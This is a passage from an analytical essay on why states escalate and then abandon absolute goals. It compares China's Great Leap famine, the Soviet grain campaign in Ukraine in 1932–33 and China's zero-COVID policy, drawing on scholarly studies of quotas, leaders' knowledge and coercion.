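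Their explanation is that the government fixed quotas before the harvest. In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tonnes of food. Region A normally grows 250 tonnes and region B grows 170, but one year in five both harvests are 20 percent smaller. A government that wants everyone to have the same amount on average sets quotas of 106 tonnes for A and 29 for B. In a bad year A grows 200 tonnes and keeps 94, while B grows 136 and keeps 107. The city still gets its full 134 tonnes, so people in A, the more fertile region, go hungry even though there is enough food for everybody.

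Planners' reliable harvest figures were usually two or more years old, so Meng and colleagues estimated the harvest that planners would have expected in each province from those figures. The larger the gap between expected and actual harvests, the less food the province kept and the more people died. They calculate that 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths would not have happened if quotas had followed the actual harvest.

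An inflexible quota of this kind can cause a famine even if nobody lies or is overzealous. But it does not explain everything the leaders did, because a government that learns of a poor harvest can still send grain back, as China's had done to some extent in 1954. Meng and colleagues also suggest that inflexible quotas appealed to the government because a village with a fixed quota gains nothing by lying about its harvest. If so, the central government's distrust of its officials helped make the quotas rigid.

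Some of these findings are open to challenge. The survival line of 804 calories corresponds to about 82 kilograms of grain a year, whereas Bramall puts subsistence at about 200 kilograms of processed grain. By his standard, the 237 kilograms that Meng and colleagues found in the average village in 1959 left little or no margin, especially if part of that weight was husk. Their sample also omits Sichuan, the province with the most deaths. Bramall estimates that rural Sichuan had only 133 kilograms per head in 1959, down from 197 in 1957, and that falling output accounted for 42 of the 64 kilograms lost. Ó Gráda maintains that the famine hit hardest in China's poorest regions and in those whose harvests had fallen furthest. His claim about harvests fits the account by Meng and colleagues, but his claim about the poorest regions is hard to reconcile with it.

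Bramall used Sichuan to test whether the leadership or local cadres had more influence on the number of deaths. He reasoned that if the centre could have imposed its will everywhere, deaths should have been highest in fertile counties with good transport, where grain was easiest to collect. He found that differences between counties looked essentially random, and concluded that the choices of local cadres had been decisive. Poor data could also produce a random pattern, and cadres can only have decided how far to carry out a policy that came from above. Still, the finding suggests that some cadres were able to carry it out less harshly.

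Ambition influenced those choices. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen 2011) compares provinces led by full members of the Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who ranked just below them. Alternates could gain much greater privileges and power through promotion to full membership, while full members had little prospect of rising further. Excess procurement was about 3 percent higher in provinces led by alternates, which added roughly 1.1 deaths per thousand people. Political rank explains about 16 percent of the excess death rate. This supports the institutional view, although hope of promotion seems to have motivated these officials more than fear did.

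Meng and colleagues checked whether political zeal could explain their results. They measured zeal by factors including the scale of earlier purges and the number of people eating in communal canteens, and found that more productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous. During the famine, a one-standard-deviation difference in productivity was associated with a difference of 0.5 standard deviations in deaths, compared with only 0.02 for the same difference in zeal. But because the analysis compares provinces with one another, it would hardly capture the effect of pressure that Mao put on all of them at once, even if that pressure killed many people.

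The percentages from these studies also can't be added together, because Li and Yang explain a fall in output, whereas the other two studies explain deaths. Rigid quotas and ambitious officials could also have worsened each other's effects. For each kilogram the harvest fell short of expectations, villages kept about 0.5 kilograms less in normal years and 0.7 kilograms less during the famine. Meng and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that the politics of the Leap aggravated an existing weakness.

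The government had more direct control over grain exports. They roughly doubled between 1957 and 1959, to 4.1 million tonnes, as China repaid Soviet loans and bought industrial equipment. Kasahara and Li (2017) estimate that these exports account for 12 percent of the excess deaths in 1960. The leaders could have stopped them without accurate reports from every village, but they would have had to believe there was a shortage.

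### Whether ignorance or will drove the escalation

In his 1984 article, Bernstein argued that Stalin's government had squeezed the peasants deliberately, whereas China's leaders had misjudged the situation, believing false reports and setting procurement accordingly. Mao gave a similar account in August 1962, when he blamed the excessive purchases on inexperience and admitted that "there was not enough grain but we insisted that there was".

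Such a mistake is easy to imagine. The state took 39.7 percent of the harvest in 1959–60, or about 67 million tonnes. If the leaders had thought the harvest was as large as the previous year's, that amount would have looked like a third of the crop, the limit Mao had named in March. They could have made this mistake by overlooking a 15 percent fall in the harvest, without believing in miraculous yields.

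Local officials also kept bad news from reaching Beijing. Bernstein's review describes six cases in which investigators later found that local authorities had intercepted letters to Mao, the Central Committee or provincial leaders. In Guizhou, a county party secretary had the police hold back 100 letters. In one of them, a cadre in the propaganda department told Mao that harvests had been exaggerated and that people were starving on a mass scale. The cadre suffered public humiliation and hard labour. Ó Gráda notes that China had no all-knowing secret police of the Soviet kind, and that Mao's doctor doubted whether Mao knew what was happening.

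Dikötter disagrees, writing in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* that Mao received many reports of the horror in the countryside and pushed to extract even more food. His best-known evidence comes from the Shanghai conference of March 1959, where Mao said that distributing resources evenly would ruin the Leap, that people starve when there is not enough to eat, and that it was "better to let half the people die" so that the other half could eat their fill.

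Bernstein reads the remark as hyperbole, although taken literally it shows that Mao accepted mass death in advance. Mao had spoken just as casually about losing half the population in a nuclear war, and the literal reading does not fit his conduct at the time. Shortly after the conference, he was worrying about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation. The historian Anthony Garnaut has argued that the "people" were industrial projects, and that Mao meant the state should cancel half of them so that the rest could get enough materials. The sentence about distributing resources fits this reading well.

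Whatever Mao meant, some people took him literally. Soon afterwards a poster in Shandong declared that he had ordered that half the population be left to starve. Investigators in Sichuan later reported that the former secretary of a commune where 14.5 percent of the members had died had said "a few dead is nothing". Bernstein thinks Mao's remark may well have encouraged subordinates to continue procurement even when it condemned people to death. If so, messages were distorted on their way down the hierarchy as well as on their way up, and a leader's careless remark could do as much harm as a false harvest figure.

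Even without the remark, there is a good case that Mao was responsible for more than an honest mistake. In the 2006 article, Bernstein put much more weight on what Mao had learned in 1958. When Mao revived the Leap, he already knew that its methods had caused epidemics, starvation and deaths, and that campaigns against rightists drove officials to use those methods. He should therefore have expected similar or greater harm the second time. Bernstein concludes that Mao wilfully ignored this lesson to pursue extreme ideological and developmental goals. This argument holds even if Mao did not know how many people were dying in early 1960.

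This account seems the most convincing because it also explains much of Mao's ignorance. After Lushan, he attacked the people most likely to tell him the truth. The party labelled some 3.65 million cadres as rightists in 1959–60, and in May 1961 it became known that 70 percent of the labels were wrong. Bernstein infers that many of these officials had refused to join in the violence or had otherwise opposed it. Because Mao punished honest officials on this scale, his ignorance can't be treated as a separate cause.

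Neither the goal nor false reports alone can explain the sequence. In late 1958 Mao kept the goal but tried to make its pursuit less brutal. Someone who cared only about the goal would have done that only if the brutality had stopped producing results. By the time of Lushan, Mao had heard from Peng and knew from his own inquiries how such campaigns went wrong, yet the pressure rose. Honest reports made him gentler when he could blame bad execution, but harsher when they came with criticism of the Leap itself.

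### The retreat of 1960–62

Mao expressed concern about abnormal deaths again in the spring of 1960, but he did not apply the pressure needed to stop them. The government took its first systematic measures that summer, when it cut urban rations and sent workers who had recently moved to the cities back to their villages to rebuild the farm workforce. By then a large proportion of the victims had already died.

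In October, Mao received the decisive report, on Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where hunger and violence had killed 1.05 million people, or 14 percent of the population. Ó Gráda cites Dikötter's description of Mao as "visibly shaken" and agrees that the news set off the changes that ended mass starvation. In November the Central Committee issued an emergency directive, known as the Twelve Articles, that ordered communes to stop taking property from villages and households without payment and let families farm small private plots. The communal canteens stayed until 1961, when the party allowed villages to close them and people went back to storing and cooking their own food.

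Relief grain came later still, in 1961, when the government drew down 30 million tonnes of reserves and sent large amounts of food to the countryside. It also imported 4.5 million tonnes that year, after net exports of 2.7 million in 1958. It was able to take these measures even though the harvests of 1960 and 1961 were both smaller than that of 1959. The Twelve Articles appeared two and a half years after the Central Committee's office circulated reports of starvation, and about nine months after deaths peaked.

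It is unclear why Mao acted on the Xinyang report after rejecting Peng's criticism. One difference is that he could blame Xinyang on other people, and so accept that a prefecture had starved without accepting that Peng had been right. He called the offenders class enemies, ordered investigations of officials at county level and below, and removed abusive cadres. The investigators wrote little about the provincial leaders who had promoted the terror.

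Mao also had practical reasons to stop. Between 1959 and 1960, state purchases fell from about 64 million tonnes to 47 million, because hungry peasants had less strength to farm and had eaten some of the seed. In October 1960, under pressure from critics of the Leap, Mao ordered a million industrial workers in Gansu back to farming and observed that nobody can do without grain. So the state may have relented because of the deaths, or because its methods no longer brought in enough grain to justify them. The timing fits both explanations, but only the first would count clearly against the view that nothing except failure makes a state give up an absolute goal.

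Other leaders changed their minds after seeing the villages or reading about them. Liu Shaoqi supported the Leap until he visited his home province of Hunan in 1961. He told people there that the Central Committee had responded to inflated yields only by procuring more grain, and that "people starved and families were torn apart" as a result. Li Fuchun, the chief planner, concluded from the Xinyang reports that policies he had championed had caused deaths.

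In January 1961 Mao postponed the party's larger goal, telling the Central Committee that building socialism should take half a century. The Leap had begun with talk of overtaking Britain in fifteen years. The state never tried the Leap's most extreme policies again, and it reduced grain procurement from almost 30 percent of output at the peak to about 10 percent by 1965. But it kept the rule that fixed each quota before the harvest. Meng and colleagues point out that under that rule, the government could guard against another famine only by keeping quotas low every year. For the next two decades it took between 6 and 19 percent of output.

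## The Soviet grain campaign of 1932–33: lower quotas and harsher penalties

Facing a similar shortage a generation before Mao's government, Stalin's government cut Ukraine's grain quota three times between August 1932 and January 1933, by about a third in all. Over the same months, its officials shot people for stealing grain, stopped supplies to whole districts and took the seed for the next harvest. According to *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024), about seven million people died in the famine, roughly 40 percent of them in Ukraine.

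### Three cuts in the quota

In *The Years of Hunger*, Davies and Wheatcroft (2004) reconstruct the campaign from party archives. The state originally wanted 6.3 million tonnes from Ukraine's 1932 harvest. After a hungry spring, it presented the national plan as a concession, because the target for peasants was 4.3 million tonnes lower than the year before. But peasants had not met the earlier target. Their obligations were only about 1 percent lower than what the state had actually taken that year, once seed-loan repayments and a levy on milling were counted. Stalin also had officials add a safety margin of 4 or 5 percent to local plans, which wiped out the reduction in many districts.

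In July, Stalin called for harsher punishment and a lower quota within a week. On the 20th he wrote to his deputies Lazar Kaganovich and Vyacheslav Molotov, demanding a law that would punish theft from collective farms with death or at least ten years' confinement. On the 25th he wrote to Kaganovich again, proposing a smaller quota for the Ukrainian farms that had suffered most. Both measures took effect in August, and the government continued to combine lower quotas with harsher penalties for the rest of the campaign.

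| Period | Ukraine's quota | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| August 1932 | Cut by 655,000 tonnes (17 August) | Death or ten years' confinement for stealing collective-farm grain (7 August) |
| October–November 1932 | Cut by 1.15 million tonnes (30 October) | Travelling courts, a halt to consumer goods for villages, seizure of seed |
| December 1932–January 1933 | Cut by 457,000 tonnes (12 January) | Blacklists, searches, fines in meat, deportations, a ban on peasants leaving Ukraine (22 January) |
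| February 1933 | Collections end (6 February) | Officials continue to collect seed and the milling levy |

The first two cuts lowered the quota to about 4.6 million tonnes (the recorded amounts do not add up exactly), and the third lowered it to about 4.1 million.

By 25 November, Ukrainian courts had imposed more than 34,000 sentences for stealing grain or failing to deliver it, including 480 death sentences. The authorities cut off supplies to 88 of the republic's 385 districts. They also blacklisted particular villages, where officials usually emptied the shops, called in debts, stopped all milling and arrested supposed counter-revolutionaries. In the blacklisted village of Gorodishche, they also cancelled the rations of villagers' relatives who worked in industry. In the Kharkov region, blacklisted farms had to pay fines in meat as well as money.

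Moscow gave Ukraine until 15 January to deliver the grain due in December, and Kaganovich toured the republic to enforce the deadline. He told district secretaries near Odessa that carefully organised searches of collective farmers, workers and party members were not going too far. When an official promised 85 percent of his region's plan by New Year, Kaganovich replied, "For us the figure 85% does not exist." He also pressed for the seizure of seed that Ukrainian leaders had tried to protect, and in the spring the state had to lend Ukraine seed.

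The government did soften one penalty in September, when the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, secretly exempted small thefts from execution. By mid-January the Supreme Court knew the outcome of 79,000 cases under the August law, and about 6 percent had ended in death sentences.

The lower quotas gave villagers little relief because villagers still could not meet them. In the grain model described earlier, no amount of coercion brings in 80 tonnes, so cutting the quota from 100 tonnes to 90 still leaves the district short, and the penalty weight keeps rising, though more slowly. Something similar happened in Ukraine, which delivered 39 percent of the plan for October and November. At the end of January it was still about 300,000 tonnes short of its quota, even though Moscow had cut that quota three times.

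Many villages never heard of the January cut because the Ukrainian leadership told the regions not to inform the districts. The districts' old plans stayed in force, so local officials had to demand as much grain as before, although Moscow now expected less. Each cut also made further failure look more deliberate. On 24 January the Politburo criticised Ukrainian organisations for failing to collect even the "thrice-reduced" plan, and it dismissed three regional party secretaries.

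The August cut was at least partly a concession, since Stalin wanted to help struggling farms and encourage the autumn sowing. The October cut looks more like an admission that the grain was not coming. Mendel Khataevich, a Ukrainian party secretary, told Stalin in December that many officials had done nothing because they thought the first quota was impossible. He believed that a smaller initial quota would have brought better results.

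### What Stalin knew

On 10 June 1932, before the harvest, two Ukrainian leaders appealed to the Politburo. Vlas Chubar warned that 100 districts needed food. Grigory Petrovsky, who had visited some of the worst-hit districts, reported famine in a considerable part of their villages and asked for 33,000 tonnes of grain. Kaganovich thought Petrovsky was preparing an excuse for not collecting the next harvest.

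In a letter of 18 June, Stalin acknowledged "ruin and famine" in a number of Ukrainian districts but insisted that the 1931 harvest had not been bad. He blamed officials for sharing out the quota mechanically without considering local conditions. Two weeks later he wanted Chubar and Stanislav Kosior, the head of the Ukrainian party, removed from the republic.

The appeals may still have had some effect. In his letter of 25 July, Stalin wrote that closer knowledge of Ukrainian affairs had shown the need to help. He had waited because he thought talk of a lower quota in June or early July would demoralise the officials who were preparing to collect the grain. He proposed cutting the original quota by about a tenth.

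Later reports met more suspicion, partly because a Soviet official who understated the harvest could hope for a smaller quota, whereas a Chinese official could win favour by exaggerating it. In September the grain-collection agency complained that local officials were understating the harvest, and that real yields were sometimes two or three times the reported ones. Yet central statisticians had estimated in August that the 1932 harvest was even smaller than the poor harvest of 1931, and Davies and Wheatcroft have no doubt that it was. In November the Politburo ordered punishment for the statisticians who had published the yield figures, on the grounds that they had encouraged theft. Stalin heard a great deal of bad news, unlike many feared rulers, but he treated much of it as bargaining or sabotage.

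Late in 1932 Roman Terekhov, the party secretary in Kharkov, reportedly warned Stalin that famine was widespread in Ukraine. Stalin supposedly answered that Terekhov should join the writers' union and make up stories for fools. This exchange comes from a 1964 newspaper article, and its original source is unclear. The evidence for early 1933 is firmer. Before the end of January, the secret police were sending frank reports of famine from Ukraine and the North Caucasus. Davies and Wheatcroft think such reports played a major part in convincing Stalin.

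On 5 February the Politburo told officials to stop collecting grain in Ukraine from the next day and to collect seed for the spring sowing instead. Between February and July it released 320,000 tonnes of grain as food for the hungry regions, equal to a fifth of the 1.6 million tonnes that the state exported in 1932–33.

In April the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to Stalin about starvation in his home district. Within a day of receiving the letter, Stalin had the Politburo send 700 tonnes of grain, and it soon granted everything else Sholokhov asked for. Stalin complained that Sholokhov should have saved time by replying by telegram. But he also told Sholokhov that the district's farmers had carried out a "go-slow" and would have left the workers and the army without bread.

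Better information therefore led to lower quotas and some relief, but it did not end the coercion. A report that villagers were starving did not by itself show why they had no grain, so Stalin could believe it and still conclude that they had hidden their grain or refused to work.

### Whether the state meant people to starve

Davies and Wheatcroft argue that the famine was an unintended consequence of the drive to industrialise and of two bad harvests, which government policy had partly caused. They found no evidence of a programme of genocide against Ukraine.

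Ellman, in *The Role of Leadership Perceptions and of Intent in the Soviet Famine*, accepts much of this but thinks that Stalin also used hunger as a punishment. Stalin had accused Sholokhov's neighbours of waging a war of starvation against the state. Ellman suggests that Stalin was blaming his enemies for what he was doing himself, as he later did in blaming the Nazis for the Katyn massacre. In a speech of 27 November 1932, Stalin called for a "knockout blow" against farms that resisted, which Ellman thinks very likely meant mass deportation but may have included starvation. He regards the travel ban and the limited relief as further circumstantial evidence.

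Ellman admits that this is not proof, and that the intended deaths may have been only a very small proportion of the total. His reading of Stalin's accusation is speculative, since Stalin may have believed it. Kosior's letter to Stalin of 15 March 1933 is more telling, because in it he wrote that many collective farmers had not yet learned "good sense" from hunger. But Davies and Wheatcroft show that two days later he joined in asking Stalin for a substantial grain loan for the Kiev region. Officials could evidently see hunger as a useful lesson and still want to limit it.

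The dispute matters for explaining why the leaders escalated. If they saw starvation as an unfortunate consequence but gave it little weight, enough of it might still have made them stop. If they wanted it as a punishment, they would at first have seen more starvation as success.

Other scholars hold that the state directed the famine at Ukrainians. Markevich and colleagues cite the historians Robert Conquest and Anne Applebaum for the view that it was deliberate terror, though Conquest later said he did not think the famine was consciously intended. Andrea Graziosi has argued that the Bolsheviks needed to repress Ukrainians to control agriculture. Ukrainians were the largest ethnic group on the most productive land and resisted collective farming especially strongly.

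Stalin's conduct gives this view some support. In August 1932 he warned Kaganovich that "we may lose Ukraine". In December the Politburo blamed the failure of the grain collections partly on Ukrainisation, the policy of promoting Ukrainian language and officials. The travel ban of January 1933 covered Ukraine and the North Caucasus, a neighbouring region where many Ukrainians lived. But nobody has found an order to starve Ukrainians, and people also starved in Kazakhstan and along the Volga. Ellman concludes that Stalin was putting pressure on peasants everywhere, and that he thought Ukrainisation had made grain harder to collect in Ukraine.

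Markevich and colleagues tested whether ethnicity affected famine mortality. They assembled interwar data on deaths, harvests, procurement and population for the provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Nobody had recorded famine deaths by ethnicity, so they examined whether mortality in 1933 was higher in provinces where Ukrainians had made up more of the population before the famine. They controlled for permanent differences between provinces, changes that affected every province in a given year, and how urban each province was.

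Among provinces that produced the same amount of grain, mortality was higher in those with more Ukrainians. Grain output per head made no difference to mortality once the share of Ukrainians was taken into account. The link between ethnicity and mortality also appeared outside Ukraine and among districts of the same province. By one estimate, if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else, famine mortality would have been 92 percent lower in Ukraine and 77 percent lower across the three republics.

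Procurement plans explain about half of this effect. The state planned to take more grain, and did take more, from provinces where more Ukrainians lived than from others with similar harvests. The researchers found the same bias in targets published in 1928, so planners were already treating these areas differently before the famine.

The study is limited because it infers who died from the make-up of whole provinces and districts, has to reconstruct harvests that the government misreported, and leaves out Kazakhstan, where more than a million people died. Still, its findings are hard to reconcile with Davies and Wheatcroft's explanation that Ukraine suffered more because it was fertile and had bad weather. They show that policy was biased against Ukrainians, but not whether leaders wanted Ukrainians to die or cared less when they did. Because of this bias, Ukrainian areas started with heavier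 quotas relative to their harvests, so the size of the quota cuts is a poor guide to how lenient they were.

### The same delivery rule under Stalin and Mao

Soviet leaders called grain delivery the "first commandment" for rural officials, who had to meet it whatever the conditions. In his 1984 comparison with China, Bernstein stressed that until 1933 the Soviet state recognised no limit on how much grain it could take. He attributed this to the revolution's urban base and to its leaders, who had requisitioned grain by force since 1918 and assumed that peasants had plenty to spare. China's Communists had come to power with peasant support, and when peasants complained about excessive grain purchases in 1955, they promised to limit them.

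Bernstein based his contrast between deliberate extraction and misjudgement on these differences. He also described the Soviet concessions of spring 1932 as a real attempt to win peasants over. In his account, the government turned to repression when peasants and local officials met their own needs first. Davies and Wheatcroft's figures suggest the concessions were much smaller, so peasants had good reason to doubt them.

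Stalin received warnings and low harvest estimates, and he repeatedly reduced the Ukrainian quota. Mao's officials, by contrast, were still demanding grain in 1959 based on harvests they had exaggerated. Famine followed in both countries because the state took its share first and the growers ate what was left, so any excess in the quota reduced their food.

Some Soviet officials tried to meet the peasants' needs before the state took its grain. In June 1932 Vladimir Ptukha, the party secretary in the Lower Volga, told his districts to arrange their plans so that each peasant would keep between 245 and 295 kilograms of grain, plus seed and fodder. In September the Politburo called this "politically mistaken" and summoned him to Moscow. In November Khataevich argued that the state should collect only what farms had left after meeting their main needs. Molotov answered that a Bolshevik must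 put the needs of the state "over and above all other priorities".

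## Zero-COVID: a reachable goal that became unreachable

Unlike the two grain campaigns, China's zero-COVID policy met its goal for about two years. Officials ended one outbreak after another by testing, tracing and quarantining, while most of the world lived with large epidemics. When the Omicron variant reached the northern city of Tianjin in January 2022, the government had good reason to trust its methods. It kept using them for eleven months, often more harshly, and then dropped most of them within a few weeks.

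China's government had already adjusted the goal once. According to *Response to global public health emergency*, a review of China's pandemic policy, the government realised that it could not prevent every case of the newer variants and adopted "dynamic zero", which allowed for cases as long as officials quickly ended each outbreak. *Effectiveness of Inactivated COVID-19 Vaccines against Delta-Variant COVID-19* dates the change to August 2021. The new goal was realistic. In *Threshold conditions for curbing COVID-19 with a dynamic zero-case policy*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023) counted 101 outbreaks between January 2020 and May 2022 in which daily cases peaked above ten, and officials eventually ended all of them.

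### How much transmission the controls had to block

An outbreak shrinks when each infected person passes the virus on to fewer than one other person on average. The basic reproduction number, R, is how many people one case would infect if nobody had any immunity or took any precautions. Controls that block a share b of those infections reduce the number to R × (1 − b), so the outbreak shrinks only if

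b > 1 − 1/R

The table applies this to four versions of the virus. The figure for the original strain is the median of 12 early studies, as given in *The reproduction rate of severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus 2 different variants*. The other three are the values Wang, Sun and colleagues (2022) used in their simulations in *Assessing the feasibility of sustaining SARS-CoV-2 local containment in China*.

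| Version | R | Share that controls must block | New infections per case if controls block 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original strain | 2.79 | 64% | 0.42 |
| Delta | 6.4 | 84% | 0.96 |
| Omicron BA.1 | 7.5 | 87% | 1.13 |
| Omicron BA.2 | 9.5 | 89% | 1.43 |

Controls that block 85 percent of infections are just strong enough to shrink a Delta outbreak. After ten rounds of transmission under these controls, a Delta outbreak that began with 100 new cases per round would have fallen to 66 per round. An outbreak of BA.2, which caused the Shanghai outbreak of 2022, would have grown from 100 to about 3,450 per round.

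Estimates of R vary widely. Ma's *How Omicron variant of coronavirus led to bursting of China's zero-Covid dykes* cites 3.2 for a Delta outbreak in Guangzhou, 8.2 for Omicron in Tianjin and, from state media, 10 to 18 for the strain circulating after the reopening. On those figures, the share of transmissions that must be blocked to stop an outbreak from growing rises from 69 percent to 88 percent, and then to between 90 and 94 percent. Omicron was also harder to detect. In Shanghai, 85 percent of cases had no symptoms, so people often passed on the virus before officials knew they had it. Even a booster dose of the vaccines used there gave only about 17 percent protection against infection.

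In 2021 Guangzhou ended China's first Delta outbreak within 28 days. *Crucial control measures to contain China's first Delta variant outbreak* credits a wider definition of close contacts, mass testing and a health code on people's phones, in addition to the routine controls. Wang and colleagues simulated whether similar measures could contain Omicron in a large Chinese city, starting each run with three infected people and adding controls in steps. With better detection of symptoms, more masks and more routine testing of workers, the city contained the BA.1 subvariant in 3 percent of runs and BA.2 in none. Adding five rounds of mass testing across whole districts raised this to 34 percent for BA.1 and 4 percent for BA.2. The city usually succeeded only when it also locked down high-risk areas and restricted movement elsewhere, which contained BA.1 in 85 percent of runs and BA.2 in 83 percent.

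Omicron therefore left elimination possible in any one city but made it less certain and more burdensome, and the chance of at least one failure grows with each outbreak. If a state has a 83 percent chance of containing each BA.2 outbreak, and the outbreaks are independent, it has only a 16 percent chance of containing ten in a row. A failure need not be final, because a city can lock down harder and for longer. But Omicron outbreaks were also more frequent and lasted longer. Tang and colleagues count 19 Delta outbreaks, which lasted 23 days on average, and 43 Omicron outbreaks in less than five months, which lasted 45 days on average. By a rough calculation from these figures, China went from fighting about two outbreaks at a time to about a dozen.

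As with the grain quotas, whether the goal was infeasible in early 2022 depends on what else the government refused to give up. It could still clear a city of the virus if it accepted the damage to people's incomes, medical care and food supplies. By the autumn, even more transmissible strains were spreading, and it was doubtful that the government could clear a city even if it accepted that damage.

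### Harsher controls after Shanghai

Shanghai had been known for its restrained response to infections, locking down streets or subdistricts instead of whole districts. In March 2022 this approach failed, and infections doubled every 3.2 days. The city locked everyone down on 1 April, but according to Ma, another 13 days passed before each case was infecting fewer than one other person on average. The outbreak ended after two months. By then residents had run short of daily necessities, and some had died because they could not get into hospital.

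Officials elsewhere could easily conclude that Shanghai had been too soft. It ended up with 53 times as many confirmed cases as Tianjin, although it has less than twice as many people. *Response to global public health emergency* attributes the difference to Tianjin's testing of its entire population and its immediate citywide restrictions. Other differences between the two outbreaks may also have mattered, but anxious officials had little reason to look for them.

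The country's leader, Xi Jinping, gave mayors more reason to be anxious. In *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* (2023), the political scientist Minxin Pei reviews the few speeches on the subject that the party made public that year. On 17 March, Xi told the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body, that "perseverance is victory" and that officials whose negligence let the virus spread would be punished. On 5 May, with Shanghai still locked down, he said the policy followed from the party's nature and principles and called for a struggle against anyone who questioned it. In July, the wider Politburo said the costs of zero-COVID had to be measured in political terms.

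Beijing repeatedly ordered local governments to avoid long mass lockdowns, but many imposed them anyway. Officials could lose their careers if they lost control of an outbreak, whereas locking down too readily meant ignoring a guideline. Wallace saw this pressure in a policy of judging every subordinate by a single number.

Some of the measures may have increased infections. Xi Chen, a health economist at Yale, said people saw the testing sites as the main places where the virus spread, because of the long queues. In Yili, a prefecture in the far west, residents complained in September of acute food shortages after three months of lockdown. Some said nearly everyone they knew had caught the virus, while officials reported only dozens of new cases a day. That month a bus taking people to compulsory quarantine crashed in Guizhou province, killing at least 27 of them. Local authorities still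 had orders to hold firm until the party congress in October.

### Health codes and the Henan depositors

The health code was a coloured signal on a person's phone. A green code gave access to public places, while a red one meant quarantine because the person was infected, possibly infected or a close contact of a case. An official could therefore confine someone remotely by changing the colour of their code.

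In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province closed their online services, and customers could not withdraw their savings. Some travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest. *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022) reported that several people who had arrived with green codes saw them turn red when they scanned in at the main railway station.

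An official investigation confirmed the complaints. *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, published in the state-run China Daily, names the two city officials who decided to give the customers red codes and the three people who carried out the decision. They turned the codes of 1,317 customers red, including 871 who were outside the province. Feng Xianbin, the more senior official, lost his party and government posts. The other official was demoted, and the three who carried out the decision received demerits. The Star's *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022) noted that the penalties came after depositors had made their allegations public.

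The penalties do not seem to have ended the practice. On 8 July, Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reported that more depositors' health codes had turned red the day before. Many said that the codes turned green as soon as they called a city hotline, which makes a medical reason unlikely.

None of this brought the country closer to zero infections. Feng held posts in the city's epidemic command centre and in the party commission that supervises the police and courts, so he had access to the tool and another use for it. A state that escalates builds new means of coercion, and its officials can use them for purposes that the original goal never required. Escalation can therefore do more harm than a comparison of lockdowns with infections would suggest.

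### From the party congress to the ten measures

The congress met from 16 to 22 October and gave Xi a third term. On 10 November the Standing Committee approved twenty measures, effective the next day, that relaxed the policy without ending it. The measures replaced city-wide lockdowns with closures of particular areas and buildings, made mass testing optional, shortened quarantine and limited contact tracing to direct contacts. Xi still called for the unswerving pursuit of zero-COVID. Local governments now had to both stop the virus and spare the economy, and many people were confused about which mattered more.

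Unrest was already growing. In mid-November migrant workers in Guangzhou clashed with police over lockdown barricades. Workers also fought security forces at Foxconn's iPhone factory in Zhengzhou. On 24 November a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi, in the far west, killed ten people. Many people suspected that a lockdown had trapped the victims, which the authorities denied. That weekend crowds in Beijing, Shanghai and other cities called for an end to zero-COVID and held up blank sheets of paper to protest against censorship. These became known as the White Paper protests.

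On 30 November Sun Chunlan, the vice-premier in charge of the pandemic response, spoke of a "new situation" and "new tasks". Guangzhou and Chongqing lifted most of their restrictions the next day. On 7 December the government issued ten measures that prohibited lockdowns, stopped contact tracing, made testing voluntary and let infected people isolate at home. Pei notes that no official media declared the end of zero-COVID and the phrase disappeared from announcements.

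### Why the government gave way

The official explanation is that conditions had changed. *Using an influenza surveillance system to estimate the number of SARS-CoV-2 infections* attributes the switch to high vaccine coverage, experience in prevention and treatment, and a virus that had become more transmissible but less virulent. This is partly true, but it doesn't explain the timing well. Researchers had seen signs since early in the year that Omicron was milder, and in November only 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster. On 27 November the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, was still pledging to maintain zero-COVID.

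Economic damage is a more plausible explanation. In *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, Zheng cites an estimate by the bank Nomura that areas producing more than a fifth of China's output were under lockdown in November, more than twice the share in October. Anonymous sources told Zheng that regional leaders, including those of Shanghai and Guangdong, had urged the party to reconsider. But the economy had fared worse in the second quarter, when it barely grew, and Xi had responded then by defending the policy more fiercely. Throughout 2022, the damage gave leaders a reason to stop, so something else must explain why they acted on it in November.

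Pei thinks that worsening local government finances mattered most. Local governments collected 7.4 trillion yuan between January and August and spent 14.4 trillion. Zero-COVID explains only part of this gap, because local governments in China always spend far more than they collect, and a slump in land sales had also cut their income. In the second half of the year, there were more and more reports of local governments failing to pay testing companies and the builders of makeshift hospitals. Pei puts the direct cost of zero-COVID in 2022 at about 229 billion yuan of extra health spending, less than 1 percent of all public spending that year. The lost tax revenue probably mattered more, and the burden fell mainly on the governments that had to run the lockdowns. Some of them may have dropped the controls quickly because they could no longer pay for them.

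The epidemic may also have already been beyond control. Pei shows that the official count of new infections fell during the fortnight around the congress, then doubled in the week from 29 October and had quadrupled by mid-November. Much of this rise came before the twenty measures, so the relaxation could not have caused that part. Pei suggests that local authorities either tightened controls for the congress or kept cases out of the figures. If they hid cases, part of the later rise only reflected more honest counting.

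*Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China after sudden exit from 'zero-COVID'* (Goldberg, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion with an epidemic model. It estimated that cases were doubling every 4.7 days between 28 October and 11 November, while testing was still compulsory. Each case was infecting 1.57 others, compared with 3.13 after the full exit. This R of 3.13 is lower than those in the table, partly because the model assumes a shorter time between one infection and the next. Even so, controls would have to block 68 percent of infections to stop cases from growing, and the paper estimates that zero-COVID was blocking between 46 and 64 percent. If some cases went undetected in October, growth would look faster than it was.

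Still, the controls had also failed to contain the virus in Shanghai in March, and the government had responded with a stricter lockdown. Failed containment explains why the policy was in trouble, but not why the leaders accepted the failure this time.

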